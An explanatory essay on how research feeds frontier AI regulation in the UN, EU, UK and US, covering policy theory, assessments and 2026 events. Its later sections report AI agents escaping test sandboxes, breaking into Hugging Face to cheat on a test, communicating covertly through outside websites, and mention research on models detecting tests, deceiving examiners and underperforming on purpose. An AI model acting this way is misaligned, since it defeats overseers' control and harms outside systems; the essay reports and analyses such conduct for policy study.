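# How Research Shapes Frontier AI Regulation in the UN, EU, UK and US, and Why Their Rules Differ

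## Frontier AI, its regulators and the uses of research

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, translating contracts and answering medical questions, whereas earlier AI systems typically did one. Frontier AI regulation is the set of laws, orders and voluntary standards that governments use to try to limit the dangers of these models. For example, the models could help people plan cyberattacks or biological weapons, and AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) could act outside their instructions. The officials who write the rules draw on computer science, political science, law, economics and policy studies.

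Frontier AI has no agreed definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists the definitions in use. The most common one covers any model that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit use this definition. A stricter one covers only models with abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Others are based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Some critics reject the term altogether as hype that distracts from the harm AI already does.

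When frontier AI is defined by relative capability, its boundary moves as models improve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts any general-purpose model or system whose performance is at most a year behind the best, so an unchanged model can drop out of the frontier because its rivals improved. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also accepts a moving boundary and sets no threshold for size or compute. A moving boundary suits researchers better than legislators, since a company needs to know whether a law covers its model. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, therefore applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). The EU's AI Act has its own category, general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations,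 a tenth of California's figure, has "high impact capabilities" (*Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, 2026).

A model built in one country can be used in others, but regulators have little power outside their own borders. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that firms headquartered in the United States and China develop most of the advanced models, outside UK jurisdiction. It adds that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are hard to control after release.

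A developer's home government can also cut off users in other countries. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American developer, to block all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. To comply, the company switched both models off for all its customers, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that the government was concerned about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but the company considered the weakness minor. According to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. British customers lost access to Fable 5 even though the UK's AI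 Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models, had helped to probe its safeguards before launch. The US government later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

### Who decides, and with what instruments

United Nations member states make decisions mostly through the General Assembly. The Assembly can bind them on matters such as the UN budget and admission to membership. On other subjects, including AI, its resolutions are recommendations, as the Guide to Humanitarian Law sets out. In November 2026, an Assembly committee approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft could not bind any company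 or government. The Security Council can adopt binding decisions, but the United States and China can each veto them.

In the European Union, the European Commission proposes legislation. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, adopt it. A regulation such as the AI Act applies directly in every member state. The Commission can add guidelines, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how developers of general-purpose models can meet the Act's duties.

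The UK Parliament can pass a statute on frontier AI but has not done so. Ministers prefer to regulate most AI "at the point of use", as the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, put it in an April 2026 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Existing regulators therefore apply general law and issue guidance in their own sectors. AISI, which is not a regulator, gathers evidence for ministers and depends on developers' voluntary cooperation.

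The United States has the most regulatory instruments. Congress can pass statutes, the president can direct federal agencies by executive order, and agencies can use powers that Congress has already given them, as the Commerce Department did with its export controls in June. States can also legislate, unless federal law overrides (preempts) theirs. Over the past year, the federal government has tried to override state AI laws mainly through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement. None of these is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that none can override state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

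Research can enter policy in different forms, which matters to anyone tracing its effect. A finding about how models evade monitoring, for example, might become a legal duty in the EU or California, advice to regulators in the UK, and a paragraph of encouragement in a UN resolution.

### What social science contributes

A laboratory test can show that a model helps a novice break into a computer, but social science is needed to work out who should have the power to withdraw the model, what evidence they should need, and what would be lost by withdrawing it.

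Scholars of institutional design ask which bodies should exist and how they should divide the work. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) argued for strengthening the loose set of international organisations that already deal with AI, which political scientists call a regime complex, and the coordination between them. They reasoned that rivalry between states, ailing international institutions and disagreement over priorities hinder deeper cooperation. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) at Chatham House, a London policy institute, started from the same deadlock and examined how a crisis might break it.

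Researchers use legal analysis to work out what a law requires, which can differ from what a quick reading suggests. The AI Act places its heaviest duties on models with systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) concludes that a model belongs in this class only if it both has high-impact capabilities and meets the Act's separate definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). Article 51, read alone, seems to require only high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The paper argues that a model could be that advanced and still pose no systemic risk because its safeguards were near-perfect. If the paper is right, a developer could try to keep its model out of the class by pointing to its safeguards.

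Economists estimate what rules cost and what they prevent, but their figures can depend heavily on their assumptions. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American trade group, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which the group's economist attributes to faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the total rests on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Legislators can use such an estimate to see what would follow if those assumptions held, but it gives them very little evidence about whether they do.

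Surveys record what experts and voters think. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed machine-learning researchers about governance. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters in the US midterm elections said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The poll does not show which rules those voters want.

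Other researchers compare AI with older technologies and problems that governments have had to manage together. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear material. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards that national authorities then apply to airlines and aircraft. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate science for governments. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American research institute, complained that writers on AI had listed many such analogies but seldom examined whether they fit.

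Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, compares the UN's new scientific panel on AI with the IPCC in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. In the IPCC, governments help set the questions and approve the summaries, while scientists control the assessment itself. This gives the reports authority with both groups, but a full cycle takes six to seven years. The AI panel cannot simply copy the procedure, because frontier models change within months and it has to report every year.

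### Weiss, Kingdon and Haas

Three older ideas from the study of policymaking help explain what happens to such research after it leaves the university. The first comes from the sociologist Carol Weiss, whose *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979) distinguished seven senses in which officials "use" research. Scholars now commonly work with three. In instrumental use, research leads to a specific decision; in conceptual use, it changes how people understand a problem; and in symbolic use, people cite it to justify a decision already taken.

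AISI's work on cheating, its term for a model doing things that the rules of its task forbid, can illustrate all three uses of research. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the institute's research suggests that cheating may become harder to detect as models grow more capable. A minister who ordered stricter monitoring because of that finding would be using it instrumentally. If the finding led officials who had worried mainly about criminals misusing AI to worry about the models' own conduct, the use would be conceptual. An MP who had long wanted a ban and quoted the finding in a speech would be using it symbolically.

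Weiss had already argued in a 1977 article that officials use research more to understand a problem than to find a solution. Looking back on that article after a career in research and policy, Conaway thinks conceptual use is probably far more common than instrumental use. It is also harder to trace, because statutes seldom cite the research that changed a minister's thinking.

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, wanted to know why governments take up some problems and neglect others. His answer, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis trace to his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, describes three streams of activity. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as needing action. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals. The politics stream includes elections, the public mood and the motives of those in power. The streams are largely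 separate, and a policy window is the short period in which someone can join them. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) argue that attention moves on so quickly that researchers may need a proposal ready before the problem becomes urgent. They add that most windows close before anything major changes.

A British bill of September 2026 brought together two of the three streams, a problem and a policy proposal, but lacked the third, political support. The problem emerged in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The campaign group ControlAI supplied the proposal, a draft law to prohibit artificial superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. The government did not back the bill, and bills from individual MPs rarely pass. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play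 Catch Up* judged it unlikely to get much further.

Kingdon's framework has gaps that matter for frontier AI. It assumes that somebody has a workable proposal ready. Hemesath (2025), in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, objects that it covers ambiguity, where people see one problem in several ways, but overlooks cases where the knowledge itself is missing. Regulators of frontier AI often lack that knowledge. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) note that the framework does not make clear who the actors in the streams are.

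The political scientist Peter Haas used the idea of an epistemic community to explain how experts influence policy. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) quotes a definition of such a community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and "an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge" about it. Its members share beliefs about causes and remedies, and governments consult them when they are unsure what to do. *The Influence of Epistemic Communities on International Political Negotiations* (2023) distinguishes these communities from interest groups, which also offer advice, by their shared standard for judging whether a claim is correct. Members lose their authority if they recommend things that their expertise does not support.

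*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography of AI safety researchers by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), who followed the researchers' online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues described a close-knit network with its own jargon, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a large influence on policy for its size. They also saw a risk of monoculture, in which members stop testing the beliefs they share.

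It is much less clear whether AI researchers as a whole form such a community. *Activism by the AI Community* argued in 2020 that they met the main conditions for influence, including access to decision-makers and more cohesion than their competitors. But some people in the field regard frontier AI as the central danger while others regard the term "frontier AI" as marketing, so a government that consults only one group will miss the other's advice.

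### From agenda to coordination

Research can affect the rules on frontier AI at six points, which follow roughly in order. The first is the agenda, where Kingdon's streams determine whether a government takes up the problem. The second is assessment, in which experts review the scattered studies and report their combined findings. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, written before the UN created its panel, Bommasani (2025) found many mechanisms for producing evidence, a few for synthesising it and none for forming a scientific consensus.

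Lawyers and officials next have to define "most capable" through a test that a company can apply to its own model. Drafters then decide what the companies covered by the definition must do. Enforcement requires people able to check a developer's claims and a legal right to see the model. The UK has the people but lacks the legal right. The Commons committee lists this among ten gaps in the country's framework, since under voluntary cooperation a developer can decline to show AISI a new model before release.

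In the last step, coordination, governments decide whether to accept one another's tests, copy one another's definitions or agree on common limits. The same committee has called for evidence on how the UK could help secure a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027, when the country holds the G20 presidency.

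## How researchers put frontier AI on government agendas

Academics were asking how governments should handle the most capable AI models several years before ministers were. In *AI Governance* (2018), Allan Dafoe of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute described the task as devising global norms, policies and institutions for "advanced AI", meaning systems substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than those of 2018. He wrote that leaders of governments and firms were already asking for advice, while scholars paid the subject almost no attention.

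Dafoe asked readers to imagine an AI company that expects one big push to give it superhuman abilities, perhaps in hacking, persuasion or strategy, within six to 24 months. Nobody would know which ability would come first, how to build the system safely or which rules would help. To prepare for this, he wanted research on what is technically possible, how firms, governments and the public would compete over AI, and what institutions people would ideally want.

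Dafoe's agenda concentrates on extreme risks, such as war between great powers or AI systems that do not share human values. He explained that markets were less likely to deal with these risks and that his intended readers already gave them priority. Many of those readers belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He was not necessarily claiming that extreme risks were likely, or more important than others.

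Several people Dafoe thanked for their help later worked to bring the idea to governments. Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, then at OpenAI, helped lead the 2023 paper that argued for regulating frontier AI. Dario Amodei became chief executive of Anthropic and in September 2026 called for slower AI development.

### The case for separate rules

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) turned the general worry into a proposal for legislators. They used the stricter definition of a frontier model, which is based on danger. It covers any highly capable foundation model (a model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks) that could threaten public safety, even if no one has found the dangerous ability yet. Many of the AI rules under discussion at the time applied to particular uses, such as policing or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues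 thought such rules would leave some of the worst risks unaddressed, for three reasons.

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" described an "unexpected capabilities problem", which is that developers cannot predict everything a model will be able to do. A model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but a particular skill, such as modular arithmetic, can improve abruptly. Users also find new abilities after release. For instance, they discovered that a model solves harder problems if they ask it to reason step by step. Other researchers disputed whether the abrupt jumps were real, but the argument can hold without them because nobody can test a general-purpose model on every possible task.

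The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably make a released model behave as they intend. They train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get around the refusals. Safeguards also have to cover dangers that developers have not yet discovered.

A developer can lose control of even a well-guarded model if someone copies it, which Anderljung and colleagues called the proliferation problem. Creating a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a finished one cost far less. When Meta let researchers apply for access to its LLaMa model in February 2023, users posted the model's trained parameters on several websites within a week, against Meta's terms.

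A regulator who waits to see who uses a model, and for what, may therefore act only after criminals have a copy. Anderljung and colleagues wanted the rules to start while a company was still developing its model, and they proposed three building blocks:

- **Standards.** Companies, academics and civil society would work out safety standards together, and governments could later make these compulsory.
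- **Visibility.** Regulators would learn what developers were doing through disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers.
- **Compliance.** Governments would make sure that companies kept to the standards. The options ran from voluntary certification, through fines, to a licence for releasing a frontier model and perhaps for developing one.

They were cautious about licences, which they thought could burden developers out of proportion to the risks of the models of 2023. They also warned that regulation can strengthen the leading companies, and admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a statute. They suggested using a very large amount of training compute as a first way to identify the relevant models, an idea that legislators later took up. The paper's 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which the proposed rules would cover.

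### Bletchley Park

Four months later, in November 2023, the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. By then "frontier AI" was an official term, and the UK's technology department had published a guide to safety practices for developers called *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*. At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, agreeing that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI.

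The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration kept the term "frontier" but changed its definition. They defined it by capability relative to the most advanced models, as the Seoul commitments later did, and added some narrow systems that could cause harm. Anderljung and colleagues had made potential danger part of the definition and excluded narrow systems because they thought more targeted rules would suit them better. The relative definition was probably easier to sign because governments didn't have to agree on how dangerous any existing model was.

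It is hard to tell how much the paper itself contributed. Some of its authors worked for AI companies, so ministers could as easily have picked up the term from developers as from scholars. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) discusses what governments might require of frontier developers, and cites the paper near the British guide, the EU's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. These four documents deal with similar requirements, but that does not show who borrowed from whom. Bommasani lists the paper among several in which experts from different institutions made some progress towards agreement on specific topics.

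### Surveys, letters and emails

Researchers used surveys as well as long papers. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) surveyed experts to find which safety practices already had support, so that companies and regulators could build on them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that reaches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In April and May 2023, they invited 92 people from AI companies, universities, civil society and a few other sectors to rate 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do. Fifty-one replied, a response rate of 55.4%. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each statement. Agreement reached 98% for the most popular statements, which included assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities and letting third parties audit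 models.

That much agreement is less surprising given that Schuett and colleagues picked people for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, and took some of the statements from practices that companies had already adopted or planned. The results reflect the views of a fairly small network of specialists rather than those of AI researchers in general. Respondents from the companies agreed more than academics did, averaging 1.54 against 1.16 on a scale from −2 to 2.

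Telling a government body before releasing a model was among the five least popular statements, although its average score was still positive. The statement that companies should avoid jumps in capability drew the most disagreement, at 16.2%, but in 2026 the heads of some of the same companies asked for something close to it.

In an open letter on 29 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. Signatories included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the businessman Elon Musk. *Future Shock* recounts that the letter also called for new regulators, tracking of highly capable systems, audits and liability for harm. Developers continued to train larger models. *The Age of AI Anxiety* (Tran, 2025) describes the official response as summits, statements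 and frameworks, with little that anyone could enforce.

Researchers also brief politicians directly, and there is experimental evidence on this method. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 offices of US state legislators about AI policy. They ran the study in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and control emails only described the think tank. The emails also presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. Schiff and Schiff then counted clicks on links to further material, webinar sign-ups and webinar attendance.

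Emails with expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control group, and emails with stories raised it by 34%. Despite this gap, Schiff and Schiff conclude that the two work equally well. Whether the email was about competition or ethics made no difference. Engagement was higher in states with more professional legislatures and in states with less experience of AI. If unfamiliarity made people curious, the same emails might have less effect now that AI is more familiar.

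Email opens, clicks and webinar attendance do not measure influence on policy. Opening an email shows, at most, that the subject line worked. A click shows a little more interest, but an assistant may have clicked, and even an hour in a webinar does not show whether a legislator changed their position or vote. The percentages are also relative to the control group, so if very few offices in that group clicked, a rise of a third still means very few offices.

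### Which dangers belong on the agenda

Two days after the 2023 letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose work it had cited, published a reply. They agreed with some of its recommendations, according to *Future Shock*, but thought that fearmongering and hype overshadowed them. In their view, talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from how companies were already exploiting workers, taking data on a massive scale and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted developers to disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce. They also objected to leaving the decisions to the industry and to academics who depend on its money, and wanted the people AI affects most to take part.

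The disagreement was more about priorities than about measures. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted disclosure, and wrote that the risks of existing systems needed urgent attention. But a legislature can take up only so many problems at once, so focusing on extreme risks could draw attention away from present harms. At Bletchley, the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, called for action on the "full spectrum" of risk, from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals. Her successor, J.D. Vance, told the Paris summit in 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Judging by these two speeches, extreme risks dropped off the American agenda, but present harms did not take their place.

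In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think that many AI executives and, surprisingly, some of the industry's fiercest critics both believe capability alone will determine what happens to society. The executives promise a century of progress in a few years, and the critics concentrate on slowing AI development. Other people treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and try to fit AI around them. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but the speed of human and organisational change to limit the effects. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so they would ask how to make the trials faster.

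Anderljung and colleagues feared that dangerous capabilities would spread, and concluded that governments should intervene early in a model's development. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available whatever governments do, so they prioritise resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand misuse and accidents, and treat the safety of the models themselves as one defence among several. The two policies are compatible, since Anderljung and colleagues also wanted DNA synthesis companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences, which is a resilience measure. But a government that put resilience first would focus much of its effort outside the AI companies.

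In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warned against drastic measures designed for superintelligence. They argued that such measures would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a technology like electricity or the internet. This objection is strongest against a ban or a compulsory pause, and much weaker against disclosure and audits, which would be useful on either view of AI.

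### The Hugging Face break-in as a test of Kingdon's model

On Kingdon's account, papers like these add proposals to the policy stream, where they remain until there is a problem to attach them to and politicians are willing to act. The July break-in at Hugging Face provided the problem. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including an unreleased prototype, in a sandbox, an isolated environment for trying out dangerous software. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, reports that the company had deliberately left some safeguards off. The agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test, and nobody noticed for days. Branch writes that researchers had warned for years that AI could find and combine software flaws by itself, but the warnings often stayed in technical reports and tabletop exercises, and policymakers frequently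 treated the danger as a future problem.

The break-in also confirmed a 2023 argument by Anderljung and colleagues that a model could do serious damage before release, while its developer was using it internally. OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, so a law that applied only to released models would not have covered the prototype.

FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* describes how members of Congress soon attached different solutions to the new problem. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, cited the break-in when they introduced a bill to make developers build "kill switches" to shut models down. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, used it to argue for more resources for CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. After Anthropic reported that its own models had also escaped from tests and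 reached outside systems, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, urged Congress to pass the FRONTIER Act, an oversight bill she had written with Obernolte. This largely fits Kingdon's account, in which people who have a proposal look for a problem to attach it to.

The Senate inquiry began in September, seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. By then Meta had also reported a breach, and OpenAI's agents were known to have used a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites to communicate, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. The week the inquiry began, a researcher named Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of caring more about competition than safety. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who opened the inquiry, drew on recent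 warnings that AI could threaten human existence.

Earlier expert advice had influenced Congress much less. AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a bipartisan Senate group recommended in 2024 that the US spend at least $32 billion over three years developing AI and safeguards for it. Congress did little to follow up.

AI developers then changed the politics of regulation. In mid-September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI models to improve more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and the Hugging Face agents had shown how a misaligned group could behave. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's,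 that companies in democracies agree on common limits, and that their governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support.

Amodei said the 2023 pause letter had not persuaded him. He thought a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn from them how to control powerful ones. He was later persuaded by a change in the models. Kapoor and colleagues are less sure about his first reason. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that the agents wrote.

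In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but objected to letting the industry police itself. Karpf observed that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept companies in their current positions could well benefit Anthropic. However, Amodei wanted governments to require other frontier companies to accept embedded evaluators too, and a company that wanted only good publicity could have asked for less.

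Politicians were willing to do only part of what was proposed. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports, and China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. But fear of catastrophe had by then put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's September meeting with Xi Jinping (the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) discusses the prospects). That month, the White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

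On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. It also has no common auditor or single method of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

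OpenAI's agents had just hacked into systems unintentionally, which clearly prompted the clause saying that companies are to make sure their models do not do this. The influence of research is harder to see. Anderljung and colleagues had recommended outside scrutiny in 2023, and nearly all of Schuett's respondents had wanted third-party audits, so the proposal was ready when the opportunity came. But large companies already have auditors and board committees for other purposes, and officials could have copied those. The accord also lacks the government enforcement that Anderljung and colleagues considered necessary.

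Frontier AI was already on the American agenda before the break-in. In June, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's models and asked developers to submit new models for voluntary review. It imposed the controls because it was worried about how people might use the models, and after July it also worried about what models might do without being asked.

The case also fits Kingdon's model less well because Amodei was active in all three streams, which the model treats as separate. His company had its own incidents to report, he wrote a plan, and he signed the accord that came out of the politics. He had also been in the scholars' network since at least 2018, and this overlap of roles makes the influence of research harder to measure.

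Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI the day after the signing. Altman declined to appear (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Hawley wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause, and the senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead. In November, Amodei outlined an early version of a possible federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It included risk assessments and audits, similar to what Anderljung and colleagues had proposed in 2023, and added embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

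## Scientific assessments and the UN debate

Politicians who want to act on a warning about AI need to know whether other research supports it, but few have time to read that research. Panels of experts therefore review existing research for governments in structured reports called scientific assessments, which seldom include new experiments. Two international assessments of AI came out in 2026: the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit.

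### From studies to a text that governments can use

The mandate for an assessment sets out what the assessment may cover. UN member states restricted their AI panel to civilian uses, so its report does not deal with autonomous weapons. The panel's work must also be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

Whoever chooses the authors has to consider nationality as well as expertise, because a government may distrust an assessment that nobody from its region helped to write.

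Scientific assessments mainly combine separate studies to work out what they jointly support. For example, Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models often detect when they are being tested. The UN panel considered this finding alongside research on models that deceive people and on models that deliberately do badly in tests, and concluded that a model could hide a dangerous ability from its examiners.

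The panel also cites studies that conflict. In American data, employment fell by roughly 15%, in relative terms, among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or pay. The panel takes the difference as evidence that a country's institutions influence how AI affects its workers. That is plausible, but the American figure covers only young workers, so some of the difference may come from which workers each study counted.

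In the review stage, people who did not write the draft look for errors and omissions. The final text then needs approval. Governments that approve a text will find it harder to disown later, but they can also weaken it before approving it. Finally, the authors and officials present the findings, usually by condensing a long report into a summary, a press release and a speech, and qualifications tend to get lost.

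The two AI assessments and the IPCC, the climate panel, handle these stages differently:

| | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the authors? | The General Assembly votes on a list of 40 from the Secretary-General | The UK government chose the chair; other governments nominate advisers, but not the writers | Governments nominate candidates and elect a bureau, which selects the authors |
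| Who approves the text? | The 40 members | The chair and the writers, after comments from the advisers | Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line |
| How long is a cycle? | One year, with short briefs in between | About one year, with short updates in between | Six to seven years |

Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues published the latest full edition of the International AI Safety Report in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and more than 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominated advisers. The report covers what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and how to manage them. The UN panel covers a wider range of subjects, including farming, schools and minority languages, and has the formal backing of the General Assembly.

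The IPCC's timetable of roughly six years between assessments would be too slow for frontier AI. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would grow more than a thousandfold in six years. It would grow roughly three- to sixfold in the ten months between the panel's first report and its next one, so an annual report also becomes outdated quickly. The panel can publish thematic briefs between reports, but these go through less scientific scrutiny, as Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator, points out, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations.

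### Resolution 79/325 and the vote of 117 to 2

Another group of experts, the Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, recommended creating the scientific panel. Minkara (2026), of the UN's Washington office, explains that the body spent nearly a year looking for gaps in the international discussion and concluded that governments lacked a common factual basis. The Assembly then created the panel, an unusually clear case of what Weiss called instrumental use.

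On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 by consensus, setting up both the panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments would discuss the panel's findings. The United States did not ask for a vote, although that day it did ask for one on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against that text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

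More than 2,600 people were candidates for the 40 places, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). A June 2025 draft of the resolution (United Nations, 2025) asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to run an open call and recommend a "closed list", which the Assembly accepts or rejects as a whole. He was to consider expertise, discipline, region and gender, along with nominations from member states. The members come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two each.

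In February 2026, the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to two, in a recorded vote requested by the United States. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

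Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the member nominated by Russia, citing the member's links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a state-owned bank. The Assembly was voting on the whole list, so Ukraine could not reject that member alone.

The United States objected more to the UN's role than to any member of the panel. Its delegate, Lauren Lovelace, spoke "with sovereignty in mind", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should keep to its "core missions" of peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition in this century. WTOP reports that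 she also said AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate".

This is wrong as a description of the panel, because its forty scientists are not allowed to recommend policy, let alone regulate or dictate it. The United States has a better case in its other objection, which is to where the process might lead. The panel's account of what makes it distinctive starts from the premise that the UN is the foremost global forum for cross-border risks on this scale, which the United States disputes. The Dialogue also has a negotiating task in 2027, so a government that wants the UN to have no part in governing AI has reason to object early.

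### Writing the preliminary report

The panel had about four months to do its work. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate. At a General Assembly session on 19 June, they explained how the members had worked (United Nations transcript, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026).

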